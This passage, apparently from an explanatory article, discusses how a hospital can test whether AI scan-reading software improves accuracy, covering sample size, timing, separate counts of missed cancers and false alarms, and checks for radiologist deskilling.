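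The test must be large enough to detect a realistic gain. Suppose a team changes the program's answer on 100 of 1,000 scans, correcting 60 mistakes and making 40 new ones, for a gain of 2 percentage points. If each change were equally likely to be right or wrong, the difference between corrections and new mistakes would typically vary by about √100 = 10, so a difference of 20 is only just convincing. With 100 scans, the same rates would give 6 corrections and 4 new mistakes, which could easily be luck.

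To choose between arrangements, the hospital should measure more than accuracy. It should time the whole job, including tie-breaks and follow-up scans, and count missed cancers separately from false alarms. Some months later, it should have the radiologists read new scans without the program and compare their results with those of colleagues who never used it. The Polish colonoscopy study found the drop in detection only because it looked at examinations that doctors did with the software off.
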